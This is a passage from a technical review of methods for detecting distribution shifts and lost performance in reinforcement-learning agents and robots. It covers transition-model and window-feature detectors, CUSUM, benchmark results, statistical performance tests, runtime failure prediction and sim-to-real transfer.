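### Errors of a learned transition model

Other detectors predict what should happen next and compare the prediction with the outcome. The best known is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider, Roscher and colleagues introduced in 2023. An engineer first records normal runs as triples of state, command and next state. Several networks then learn to predict the next state from the other two, and each gives a probability distribution instead of a single guess. During operation, the detector draws several possible next states from each network and measures how far the actual next state is from the closest draw:

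$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\,\big\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

The subscript m indexes the networks and k indexes the draws. Using the closest draw avoids false alarms where normal outcomes vary. If a ball can bounce left or right, some draws will predict each direction, and one will probably be close to the actual outcome. If a robot's foot slides on ice, it ends up somewhere none of the draws predicted, so the score is high even if the robot's new posture is common.

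This method has the opposite weakness to the first. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes between reaching states rarely met in training and being in an environment with different transitions. It notes that methods for detecting changed transitions can't identify unfamiliar states as the cause of trouble. If a robot enters a part of the yard it has never visited, the ground may behave exactly as predicted, leaving the detector no changed transition to flag.

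How far ahead the model predicts also affects which changes a detector catches. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, compared predictions 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead. A slowly drifting sensor was much easier to detect with the longer predictions, while one-step predictions were best for a sensor that had shut down. A detector that predicts 20 steps ahead also has to wait 20 steps before it can check the prediction.

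### Features of a time window

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, takes the last ten values of each sensor reading and computes many statistics from them (794 per reading, according to *DEEDEE*), such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. A separate isolation forest scores the statistics for each reading, and DEXTER averages the scores. An isolation forest consists of many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the normal data at random values. Unusual points end up alone after fewer splits, so a short path through the trees gives a high score.

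Most of those statistics may be unnecessary. The detector in *DEEDEE* keeps only two, the window's average and a measure of how close the latest value is to the earlier ones. The paper reports that this detector needs about 600 times less computation than DEXTER and is on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong existing detectors.

Both detectors treat each reading separately and ignore the commands. If the robot's legs began to swing together instead of in opposite directions, each hip angle could still follow its usual pattern, and neither detector would respond.

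### Adding up weak evidence

Any of these scores can feed into CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a procedure that E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total g of how far the scores e exceed their normal average ν:

$$g_t=\max\big(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k\big)$$

The small allowance k makes the total drift downwards in normal conditions, though never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the scores normally average 1, the allowance is 0.1 and the threshold is 4. If a change raises the average score to 1.3, the total grows by an average of 0.2 per step and triggers the alarm after about 20 steps, even if no single score stands out. An isolated score of 3 adds only 1.9, and the total falls back over the next 19 steps or so.

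Nasvytis and colleagues add CUSUM, without the allowance, to DEXTER and PEDM, and aim for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. In their published procedure, the running total can fall below zero while they choose the threshold but not while the detector runs. The total can therefore climb higher during detection than it did in the normal episodes used to choose the threshold, so the true false alarm rate may exceed 1%.

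CUSUM can't add information that its input lacks. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, OOD-RL-Bench, a CUSUM detector had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance.

### Nine changes to a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench tests eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing on a pad. The lander has eight readings (position, speed, tilt, rate of turning and whether each leg touches the ground) and four commands (fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing). Mittag and colleagues trained one policy, froze it and recorded 30 normal runs for the detectors to learn from. They made 20 more runs for each of nine changes, introducing the change a third of the way through each run.

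Four of the changes were applied while the lander was flying, and the other five were written into finished recordings. For each change, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and the average number of steps until it raised an alarm. An average of 334, the maximum, means that the detector never raised one.

| Change | Applied | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
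| Noise in the readings | in recording | window features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | in recording | window features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | in recording | window features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | in recording | kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Late readings | in recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Every movement enlarged | in flight | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
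| Stuck engine command | in flight | kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | in flight | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | in flight | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

Detectors can catch four of the five changes to the readings almost perfectly. Changes in how the lander responds are harder to detect. The two hardest changes to detect alter the relation between commands and readings but leave many individual readings ordinary.

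PEDM's high AUROC for enlarged movements doesn't mean it detects them quickly. It ranked changed steps above normal ones 92.7% of the time but took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data. The window detector had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, and raised the alarm after 27 steps. Its threshold was a high percentile of the normal scores, which allows more false alarms, so the two delays can't be compared fairly.

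The movements were also 2.2 times their normal size. When they were only 15% larger, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608. Few real faults double every movement of a vehicle, so an operator would probably get an AUROC closer to 0.608 in the early stages of a fault.

The low score for the main-engine change may partly reflect how the benchmark labels the data. Every step after the start of the change counts as changed, even when the main engine is off and the physics is normal. If the engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and no better than chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.636. The paper doesn't separate the two kinds of step. However, the labels don't explain why PEDM raised no alarms at all.

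When the engine command is stuck, the best detector responds to the unusual positions and speeds that result from the lander repeating one command. It doesn't use the commands themselves, so the fault is detectable partly because it has already pushed the lander off course. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the changed steps would also flag 51% of the normal ones.

Finally, the table shows the best of eight detectors, selected after the results were known, but an operator has to choose a detector before knowing which change will come. PEDM had the highest average AUROC over all nine changes (0.874), followed by the window features (0.839).

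### Six environments and fifteen detectors

A ranking based on one lander and one policy has narrow support. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the benchmark to six environments with ten trained policies each. The environments are LunarLander, Acrobot (a swinging double pendulum), three simulated robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

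They again compared each changed run with an unchanged run at the same time step. To show why this is necessary, they labelled the later part of normal runs as changed. Eight of the fifteen detectors significantly separated this part from the earlier part. The control also changes conclusions about detector design. In a pilot with one policy and no control, using the agent's commands seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, but with the control and ten policies the gain was 0.01.

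The paper's new detector, ACTI, learns to predict each step both forwards and backwards. It compares the two predictions, measures how far the result is from its usual value at that point in an episode, and averages over 20 steps. A version that predicts only forwards did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so the researchers recommend the simpler version.

Some of the nine changes dropped out before any detector ran. The researchers first measured how much each change altered the data at different strengths, and kept a change only if they could produce five distinct levels of effect. Of the 54 combinations of change and environment, 15 failed:

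- Late readings failed in four environments because a longer delay sometimes altered the data less. This could happen with a regular gait, since a delay of a whole stride brings the readings back into step.
- Changes tied to one command also failed in four, either because the policies used the command too rarely or too often, or because there were too few distinct levels.
- Enlarged movements, both constant and gradual, made the simulation unstable for all three robots.

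Only noise, readings set to zero, shifted readings and stuck actuators passed everywhere. On these four changes, ACTI had an average AUROC of 0.958, PEDM 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905. At the weakest level of change, the averages were 0.923, 0.827 and 0.780 respectively. These averages leave out the changes that were hardest to detect on the lander, so they are weak evidence of how well detectors handle a typical mixture of faults.

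The hard changes mostly remained hard to detect in the environments where they passed. For late readings, the best AUROC was 0.733 on LunarLander and 0.720 on Breakout. For a change tied to one command, it was 0.645 on Acrobot but 0.897 on Breakout. This version of the change shrinks movements, whereas the original enlarged them. Enlarged movements were easy to detect on Acrobot, where ACTI and PEDM both scored about 0.95.

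None of the fifteen detectors uses the reward, and when only the reward changed, their scores stayed exactly the same.

### The same change under different detectors

Tests by Nasvytis and colleagues show that detecting a change can depend heavily on the choice of detector. They trained policies with independent noise and then, at a random moment in an episode, made each noise value depend strongly on an earlier one, without making the noise larger. In the tilt loop, correlated errors made the robot sway about 60% more than independent errors of the same size, so a monitor should detect such a change.

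In the simplest test of PEDM and DEXTER, the observation is pure noise. Before the change, the noise values are independent, so the best prediction is their average and PEDM's prediction error is the noise value itself. The change makes each value depend on an earlier one, but the errors stay the same size, so each single step still looks normal. PEDM scored 0.51 when each value depended on the previous one and 0.50 when it depended on the one before that. DEXTER, which computes correlations within a window, scored 0.89 and 0.83.

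The pattern was similar when the noise affected the readings in three control tasks. PEDM's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.62 in 15 of 18 tests. The other three were all in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. PEDM scored 0.81 to 0.87 there when each noise value depended on the previous one. On the cart-pole task, DEXTER with CUSUM raised an alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average, and PEDM with CUSUM after 79 to 199.

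Physical changes often reversed the order. Nasvytis and colleagues ran both detectors on five changes from an earlier benchmark, such as extra force, noisy actions and a different body mass, each in a "minor" and a "severe" version:

| | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Minor changes | 0.59–0.82 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Severe changes, except mass in Reacher | 0.90–1.00 | 0.55–0.71 |
| Severe mass change in Reacher | 0.56 | 0.73 |

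DEXTER did worse on most of the severe changes than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to its need for a longer stretch of data.

PEDM's score of 0.56 could be a dangerous failure or no failure at all, depending on how much the changed mass lowers the agent's return, which the paper doesn't give. Reacher's arm moves in a horizontal plane, so heavier links don't pull it down, and the changed mass may hardly affect its movements. The word "severe" doesn't indicate how harmful the change is either. The five changes come from the paper that introduced PEDM, which, as Nasvytis and colleagues quote it, defines a perturbation as severe if it changes "the semantics of the system", regardless of how much damage it does.

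Reacher also has the clearest cases of a high AUROC without a useful alarm. With a severe external force, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, but PEDM with CUSUM took about 201 steps to raise an alarm, nearly the whole episode.

### Corrupted images in Pong

Another approach uses the policy's own network as the detector. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested Monte Carlo DropConnect, which runs the same input through the network several times, switching off random connections each time. The score is the spread of the outputs, which should in theory be larger for unfamiliar inputs. They compared this method with an ensemble of separately trained networks that process the same input.

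One study altered each environment in many ways, then tested the detectors only on versions in which the trained agent failed. Studies rarely choose test cases by whether the change harms the agent. In the video game Pong, the agent failed on almost all versions with corrupted images.

DropConnect missed most of the damage from pixelation, which makes an image blocky by shrinking it and enlarging it again. Its average AUROC was 0.589 when the image shrank to 40% of its size and 0.558 at 30%. It did better with motion blur, scoring about 0.67 to 0.70, and with the strongest random noise, scoring about 0.82.

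A more damaged image can be harder to detect. The ensemble detected the milder pixelation fairly well, at 0.823, but scored only 0.634 on the stronger one. Its score also fell from 0.897 to 0.834 as motion blur increased. The drop for pixelation may be because strong pixelation wipes out the small ball, leaving a plain image on which the networks give similar outputs. By contrast, both methods detected random noise better as it got stronger.

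Results also varied between trials. On the cart-pole task with gravity at eight times normal, DropConnect's AUROC ranged from 0.693 to 0.992 over five trials. The paper's main tables show the best trial for each case, which makes the methods look more reliable than they are.

### Changes that never reached the policy

Most of the scores above don't measure harm. Mittag and colleagues added the noise to finished recordings, after the policy had already landed the craft using clean readings. The loss of return was therefore zero in every such run, however large the noise.

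Editing a recording can also make a fault look easier or harder to detect than it would be in operation. In the tilt loop, a two-degree bias moved the average reading by only 0.8 degrees, because the robot leaned the other way in response. Adding the same bias to a recording of normal walking would move the average by the full two degrees, giving a monitor that looks only at single readings about six times as much evidence per reading. The near-perfect score for shifted readings on the lander may therefore be too high.

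A two-step delay in the readings made the tilt loop swing more and more widely until the robot fell. Those swings would be easy to detect, but they are absent from a recording with delayed readings written in afterwards, so 0.697 may understate how visible a real delay is. An alarm that depends on the swings would still come late, because the swings are themselves the harm.

The six-environment study set the strength of each change by how much it altered the data, without looking at any detector's score. This prevents the researchers from picking strengths that favour their own method. But a "level 3" change could ruin one policy and leave another unaffected, because the levels don't measure harm to the agent. For changes applied during operation, the same procedure could set strength by lost return instead, and the scores would then show how easily detectors catch each change at a given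 amount of harm.

Nasvytis and colleagues chose noise levels that lowered the agent's return by about 1, 25 or 50%. They measured those losses under independent noise, with a policy trained for it. The detectors had to find a change from independent to correlated noise, but Nasvytis and colleagues don't report how much return the policy lost after that change.

### Harm and detection in the same experiment

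Danesh and Fern are among the few who measured both the policies' returns and the detectors' scores. They applied four sensor faults and four dynamics changes to frozen policies in seven environments. The sensor faults were noise, drift, wrong calibration and shutdown. The dynamics changes were wind from either side, altered gravity, and altered body parts or engine power. The table gives averages over each group of four faults or changes for six of the environments. The AUROC is also averaged over four detectors, all based on prediction error.

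| Environment | Return lost: sensors | Return lost: dynamics | AUROC: sensors | AUROC: dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 13% | 18% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| LunarLander | 31% | 51% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Ant | 34% | 39% | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| HalfCheetah | 27% | 29% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 29% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 24% | 35% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

In the seventh environment, Acrobot, the dynamics changes also did more harm and were harder to detect.

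The difference in harm depends on the sizes of the changes Danesh and Fern chose. They altered at most a fifth of the readings and avoided changes that made the policy fail quickly, because a crash is easy to detect. The difference in detectability is stronger evidence. In HalfCheetah, the two groups of changes reduced return by nearly the same amount, which is close to the equal-loss comparison suggested in the previous section, and the dynamics changes were still clearly harder to detect.

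Some of the losses are puzzling. In Ant, the return fell by 41% when gravity rose by at most 7%, yet robots in other studies tolerated much larger physical changes. The AUROC figures come from comparing later steps with earlier ones in the same run, so they may include some of the drift that the matched comparison removes.

The detectors raised far too many false alarms to be usable. With CUSUM, they raised an alarm about 5 to 7 steps after a change, but they also flagged roughly 10 to 18% of normal steps. If false alarms came independently at a rate of 12%, one would occur about every eight steps even without a change. Danesh and Fern say the false-alarm rate has to fall by orders of magnitude.

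### A mirrored camera

In Wibowo and colleagues' two-position example, a detector cannot find the changes until the agent moves. The agent's usual starting side switches from left to right at the same time as the camera starts swapping the two sides, so the first image still shows the agent on the left in 70% of episodes. If only the camera had changed, that share would drop to 30%, and an ideal test with a 1% limit on false alarms would need about 14 episodes to detect the change.

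Suppose the agent earns one point per episode for being at a charging station on the left. Its policy is to stay still if the image shows the agent on the left and to move left otherwise. Before the changes, it earns the point every time.

After the change, the agent starts on the right in 70% of episodes, but the image shows it on the left, so it stays there and earns nothing. Every image and every step looks normal. In the other 30%, the agent starts at the station, but the image shows it on the right. It tries to move left and a wall stops it, so the image still shows it on the right. A transition model such as PEDM would flag this failed move at once, because the same command always used to produce an image of the agent on the left. A detector that scores single images would never respond, since both images are common in normal data.

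All the evidence therefore comes from the episodes in which the agent earns its point. On average, the agent fails 2.3 times before the first such episode. An operator could detect the fault in the very first episode by having the agent move right and back as a test before it starts work.

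## Detecting lost performance instead of changed conditions

An ideal detector of changed data raises an alarm as soon as a green indicator light turns red, even though the robot walks as well as before. An operator who gets many such alarms will start to ignore them. The alternative is to monitor the robot's performance and raise an alarm only when it drops. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that warning systems for deployed models in general should ignore benign changes, and that continuous monitoring shouldn't increase their rate of false alarms.

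### Testing results against a guaranteed limit

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, built such a test for robots. Each attempt at a task gets a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), for example 0 if a robot arm lifts a mug and 1 if it doesn't. The policy trains in a random sample of environments, and a theorem from statistical learning theory (a PAC-Bayes bound) then gives an upper limit on its average score in all environments of the same kind. The limit is the average score in the sample plus a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. For an arm trained on 500 simulated mugs, the limit was 0.1, with 99% confidence.

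After deployment, the robot makes n attempts. Let τ be the amount by which their average cost exceeds the limit. If the new environments are no harder than the old ones, the probability p of an average cost this high is at most

$$p\le e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. Suppose the arm fails in five of ten attempts. Then τ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and p is at most e^(−3.2), or 0.041. With the usual threshold of 0.05, that is enough for an alarm. Milder losses take much longer to establish:

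| Failure rate after the change | τ | Attempts needed | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 10 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 38 | about 11 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 150 | 30 |

A detector that tracks performance ignores harmless change, but it needs failures as evidence. At a failure rate of 30%, the arm has to drop about 11 mugs before the detector raises an alarm.

The test needs so many attempts partly because the inequality has to hold for every kind of loss between 0 and 1. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, an engineer can calculate the exact probability of a given number of failures. At a true failure rate of 10%, the probability of four or more failures in 13 attempts is 3.4%. An exact test could therefore detect the 30% failure rate after about 13 attempts and four failures.

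Farid and colleagues also run the test in the other direction, to confirm that conditions are no worse than in training. If neither test is conclusive, the answer is "unknown". Confirming this is slow for a good policy, because its normal performance leaves little room for improvement. By the same formula, the arm would need more than 150 attempts without a failure for confirmation.

### Bowls, obstacles and wind

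When Farid and colleagues had a robot arm grasp bowls instead of mugs, their tests raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. They also had the real arm grasp mugs from an increasingly wide area. It failed more often as the area grew, and the tests raised an alarm when the range of positions reached half a metre.

The researchers compared their cost-based tests with two standard detectors, MSP and MaxLogit, on a simulated drone that chooses a manoeuvre from a depth image and incurs a higher cost the closer it gets to an obstacle. The standard detectors treat low confidence in the network's top choice as a sign of unfamiliar input. In one setting, a new arrangement of obstacles left the drone's expected cost almost unchanged (0.02 lower), yet MSP raised an alarm for 100% of the batches of environments and MaxLogit for 98.6%, compared with 0.1% for the cost-based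 tests. The standard detectors also raised alarms in easier environments, but they caught more of the changes that raised the cost only slightly.

On a real drone, a fan produced wind of up to about five metres per second. The evidence grew as the wind increased, and the tests raised an alarm when the wind was strongest. The drone's depth image doesn't show wind, so a detector that uses only the policy's outputs would miss it, though a transition model might detect it. Narrower gaps between obstacles gave a less clear result. After ten flights the upper limit on p was still 0.19, so an average cost about 0.29 above the guaranteed limit wasn't enough to raise an alarm.

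A test that measures performance can also catch an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, which is very hard to do by detecting changes in the data. The CoinRun agent described earlier missed about 41% of the moved coins. If it had been guaranteed to miss no more than 10%, sixteen levels would be enough to detect the failure, provided that someone recorded whether the agent collected each coin.

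### Giving more weight to the steady parts of an episode

In many tasks, the reward is steady in some parts of an episode and erratic in others. A small drop in a steady part is much stronger evidence than the same drop in an erratic part, but a test on the episode's total treats them alike. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, estimate from recordings of normal episodes how the rewards at different times vary together. With Σ for this covariance matrix, they score new rewards r by a weighted sum:

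$$s=\sum_t w_t\,r_t,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

Here **1** is a column of ones. If the rewards at different times are uncorrelated, each weight is one divided by the variance at that time.

Suppose an episode has two parts, whose rewards normally vary with standard deviations of 1 and 10 points, and a fault lowers each reward by one point. The plain total drops by 2 points, about a fifth of its standard deviation of roughly 10. The weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 0.01, drops by 1.01, about one full standard deviation. The number of episodes needed to detect the fault shrinks with the square of the ratio of drop to standard deviation, so the weighted test needs about a twenty-fifth as many.

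Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test does better than the weighted test if the rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers every step's expected reward equally. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the weighted test is still at least as powerful as a comparison of plain averages, given enough data.

Farid and colleagues test a batch of attempts once. If an operator repeats a test after every attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm grows. To account for this, Greenberg and Mannor join randomly chosen recorded episodes into simulated monitoring periods, run their test throughout each period, and set the threshold so that 5% of the periods contain a false alarm. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one. In their experiments, the actual false alarm rates came close to 5%.

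The experiments used frozen trained agents in three simulated tasks (a pendulum, HalfCheetah and a humanoid), with 100 monitoring periods of 30 or 50 episodes for each change. The weighted tests detected an increased penalty for motor effort, and noise added to the pendulum's actions, in every period, usually within a few episodes. The plain average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard test for a shift in several averages at once) did very poorly on the same changes. On the pendulum, the plain average missed even a tripling of the effort penalty.

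A higher effort penalty changes only the reward, so the detectors in the previous section would miss it. The weighted tests detect it because the simulator applies it immediately. On a real robot, someone would first have to enter the new penalty.

The weighting can also mislead. With a longer pendulum, the total reward fell but the most heavily weighted steps improved slightly, so the basic version of the test failed to detect the drop. With a shorter pendulum, the weighted steps got worse and triggered an alarm, even though the average reward rose. Greenberg and Mannor welcome such alarms as early warnings, but they are false alarms if the aim is to detect only lost return. The most reliable choice was to run the plain average, Hotelling's test and a version of the weighted test in parallel. This had little downside and gave at least reasonable results for every change they tried.

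All of these tests need a good record of normal performance. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 recorded episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results for HalfCheetah. Collecting these episodes is easy in a simulator but a lot of work on a real robot.

### Tolerating small losses and working with few outcomes

An operator may not want an alarm for every small drop in performance, so *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* tests whether performance has become significantly worse. The method calculates a cautious upper estimate of the normal average loss and a cautious lower estimate of the average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower estimate exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower estimate is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it as often as they like.

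*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to cases where true outcomes are hard to obtain. Suppose a camera system classifies 1,000 of a robot's deliveries and marks 12% as failed. A person checks another 50 and finds five failures, but the camera system marks only three. Its estimate is therefore four percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 16%. The correction is right on average however inaccurate the camera system is, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The experiments covered image classification, language models and telecommunications, but no trained agents.

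An average over the whole time since deployment responds slowly to a late change. If a robot fails in 10% of its first 900 deliveries and 30% of later ones, the overall failure rate doesn't reach 15% until it has made another 300 deliveries, 90 of them failures. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method for detecting a change that begins partway through the data. The more the loss increases, the shorter the method's expected delay.

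### Predicting a failure during the task

The tests of Farid and colleagues work only after attempts have ended. If a robot is carrying something fragile, its operator would rather be warned before the robot drops it. Researchers studying robots that learned by imitation have recently tried to predict failures while the task is still under way.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) describes a method that raises an alarm only if the observations seem unfamiliar *and* the policy's choice of action seems uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, the method trains a network on successful runs to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copying error is large for observations unlike those in training. To measure uncertainty, the method samples many possible movements for the same observation and calculates their entropy.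 If the samples form two tight groups, one passing an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the entropy is low even though the variance is large.

The alarm was tested on five tasks, with changes such as new block sizes and a rope in a different position. The policies still worked under some of these changes and failed under others.

| Alarm requires | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
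|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 91% | 65% |
| Either sign | 100% | 5% |

On average, the combined alarm came 30% of the way through the time allowed. It raised false alarms in a third of successful runs, which is still too many for most uses. A stricter threshold reduced this to 16%, but it caught only 72% of the failures and caught them later. An older detector, which measures the distance from clusters of normal internal features, was much worse and raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

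A robot can succeed even when the features inside its network are unfamiliar. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested this on a large pretrained robot policy in twelve sets of altered simulated tasks. Its AUROC compares failed runs with successful runs under the same kind of change, so a detector can't score well just by detecting the change. The random-network detector scored between 0.542 and 0.968. The clustering detector scored between 0.362 and 0.948, and the low of 0.362 means it usually rated successful runs as more unusual than failed ones.

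Lee and Har's own method makes small random changes to the policy's weights and measures how much the resulting actions differ. It averaged 0.866, compared with 0.736 for the random-network detector and 0.625 for clustering. But the random-network detector did better on a real robot arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and then had to pick up a black one, scoring 0.948 to the new method's 0.862. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure may coincide more often in a single, tightly controlled task. The robot test had only 50 runs, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

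*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found novelty detectors less useful on real hardware. Two raised false alarms in 51% and 60% of successful runs, while two detectors based on the policy's actions caught only 4% and 22% of failures. The paper's own method caught 60% of failures, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that novelty detectors tend to flag a run as a failure too early.

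An alarm 30% of the way through a task can also be too late if the robot has already made its mistake. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, had an AI model mark the moment each failed run went wrong, and counted only alarms at or before that moment. Their detector reads the policy's internal activations. It learns from the steps before the mistake, because later steps show only what a run looks like once it has failed. Its score is the average share of failures caught in time as the false alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%.

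In simulation, the detector scored 68% on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that needed a skill absent from its training. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks but only 26% on an unfamiliar one, not much better than random. Podolinsky and colleagues chose thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed failures, and refused to certify a threshold if the data didn't support both limits. The certified limits always held on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar ones the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86% of cases, depending on the target. The guarantee depends on new runs resembling those used to set the threshold, so it is least dependable after a change.

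How much an operator can trust an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 70% of failures and raises false alarms in 20% of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, as in many test sets, 78% of alarms are correct. If 5% of runs fail, that share drops to 16%.

### Late costs, rare disasters and unmeasured harm

A test for lost performance needs someone or something to measure performance. A robot arm can check whether it is holding a mug, but a hospital may not know for weeks whether a treatment worked. The measurement can also be wrong, as it was when the yard camera counted failed deliveries as successes.

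Such tests detect an increase in rare disasters too late. Suppose a vehicle normally crashes once in 10,000 trips, and a fault raises the rate to once in 1,000. Farid and colleagues' formula would need about 1.8 million trips to detect the difference, even if the guaranteed limit on the crash rate were equal to the normal rate. An exact test would usually need only one or two crashes, but it can't raise an alarm before the first crash.

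A graded cost can help because it also counts near misses. In one version of the drone's cost, passing an obstacle at half a metre or more scores 0, passing at 25 centimetres scores 0.5, and a collision scores 1. A drone that starts flying too close to obstacles therefore produces evidence on every flight. Farid and colleagues also suggest testing *predicted* costs, so that the robot doesn't have to fail first. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does something similar within a task by forecasting the result of a proposed action and estimating the risk of failure before the robot carries it out. But such a forecast comes from a learned model, which the change may also have made wrong.

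These tests can't detect harm that the measured cost leaves out, such as trampled flowerbeds. The owner can add a separate cost for each kind of damage, but each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. Lowering each threshold to 0.0025 reduces that chance to about 5%, but each test then needs twice as many attempts to detect the same loss.

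## From simulator to robot: which differences matter and what domain randomization does

Most of the simulated tests described so far changed only one thing. When an engineer copies a policy from a simulator to a real robot, the motors, delays, friction and sensors all change at once. If the robot falls, the engineer can correct one difference in the simulator, train a new policy and try again. If the robot then walks, that difference mattered. Researchers ran several careful experiments of this kind between 2018 and 2020. Robots and simulators have improved since, so the exact figures are out of date, but the experiments are still useful because they compare causes of failure on real hardware.

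### Motors and delays in walking robots

Minitaur is a four-legged robot about half a metre long. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), researchers trained policies for it in a standard physics simulator, but the real robot fell at once when it ran them. They then took a Minitaur apart to measure and weigh its pieces, and corrected two features of the simulated control loop.

One difference between the simulator and the robot was the motor model. Even with a textbook model of an electric motor, policies that worked in simulation often made the real robot sink down or fail to lift its feet, because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. The other difference was delay. The simulator carried out commands and returned readings instantly, while on the robot it typically took 15 to 19 milliseconds for the network to receive a reading that showed the effect of its command.

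The researchers then trained three groups of 100 trotting policies and ran each group's best three on the robot, three times each. Policies trained in the original simulator did well in simulation but poorly on the robot. Adding random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons to that training didn't close the gap. Policies trained with pushes in the corrected simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made the policies fail.

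Practice at recovering from shoves therefore did not make up for an inaccurate motor model. A likely reason is that the control loop works as before once a shove ends, whereas a wrong motor model or an unexpected delay affects every correction the robot makes.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used a robot that was harder to simulate. ANYmal has springs in its joints, and its commands pass through several layers of software and electronics. Standard equations describe its rigid legs well, but not how commands become torques at the joints. The team therefore trained a neural network on data from the real joints to predict the torques, and used it inside the simulator. With a policy trained in this simulator, the real robot followed changing speed commands for five minutes without a failure. With policies trained using ideal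 motors or a motor model derived by hand, it fell before completing a single step.

In both experiments, the differences that made the policies fail were in how commands became torque, so they were action changes. Differences in the ground and body weight mattered less, but both teams had measured or estimated the robot's physical properties beforehand, so the results don't show that a badly wrong mass would have been harmless.

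### Averaging over many simulators

If engineers can't measure a property accurately, they can train the policy on many possible values of it. This is domain randomization. At the start of each training episode, the computer draws settings λ, such as masses, friction and delays, from a distribution P. Training then looks for the policy with the best average return J over these simulators:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P}\big[J(\pi,\lambda)\big]$$

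The hope is that the real robot will behave like one more draw from P.

The small tilt loop shows what this average does. Suppose the policy answers each tilt with a correction of k times the tilt, the motors deliver b times the commanded correction, and a random push n with a standard deviation of one degree arrives at every step:

$$x_{t+1}=(1.2-b\,k)\,x_t+n_t$$

The reward at each step is minus the squared tilt. As long as the bracket stays between −1 and 1, the squared tilt settles at an average of 1/(1 − (1.2 − bk)²). The engineer doesn't know how strong the real motors are, so half of the training episodes use weak motors (b = 0.5) and half use strong ones (b = 1.5). The table gives the average squared tilt, so lower is better:

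| Policy | Weak motors | Strong motors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2.4, best for weak motors | 1.00 | falls | falls |
| k = 0.8, best for strong motors | 2.78 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| k = 1.09, best on average | 1.75 | 1.23 | 1.49 |

Randomization produces the third policy, which is best in neither simulator. It is a sensible choice for an engineer who knows nothing about the motors, but a policy trained for the robot's actual motors would do better.

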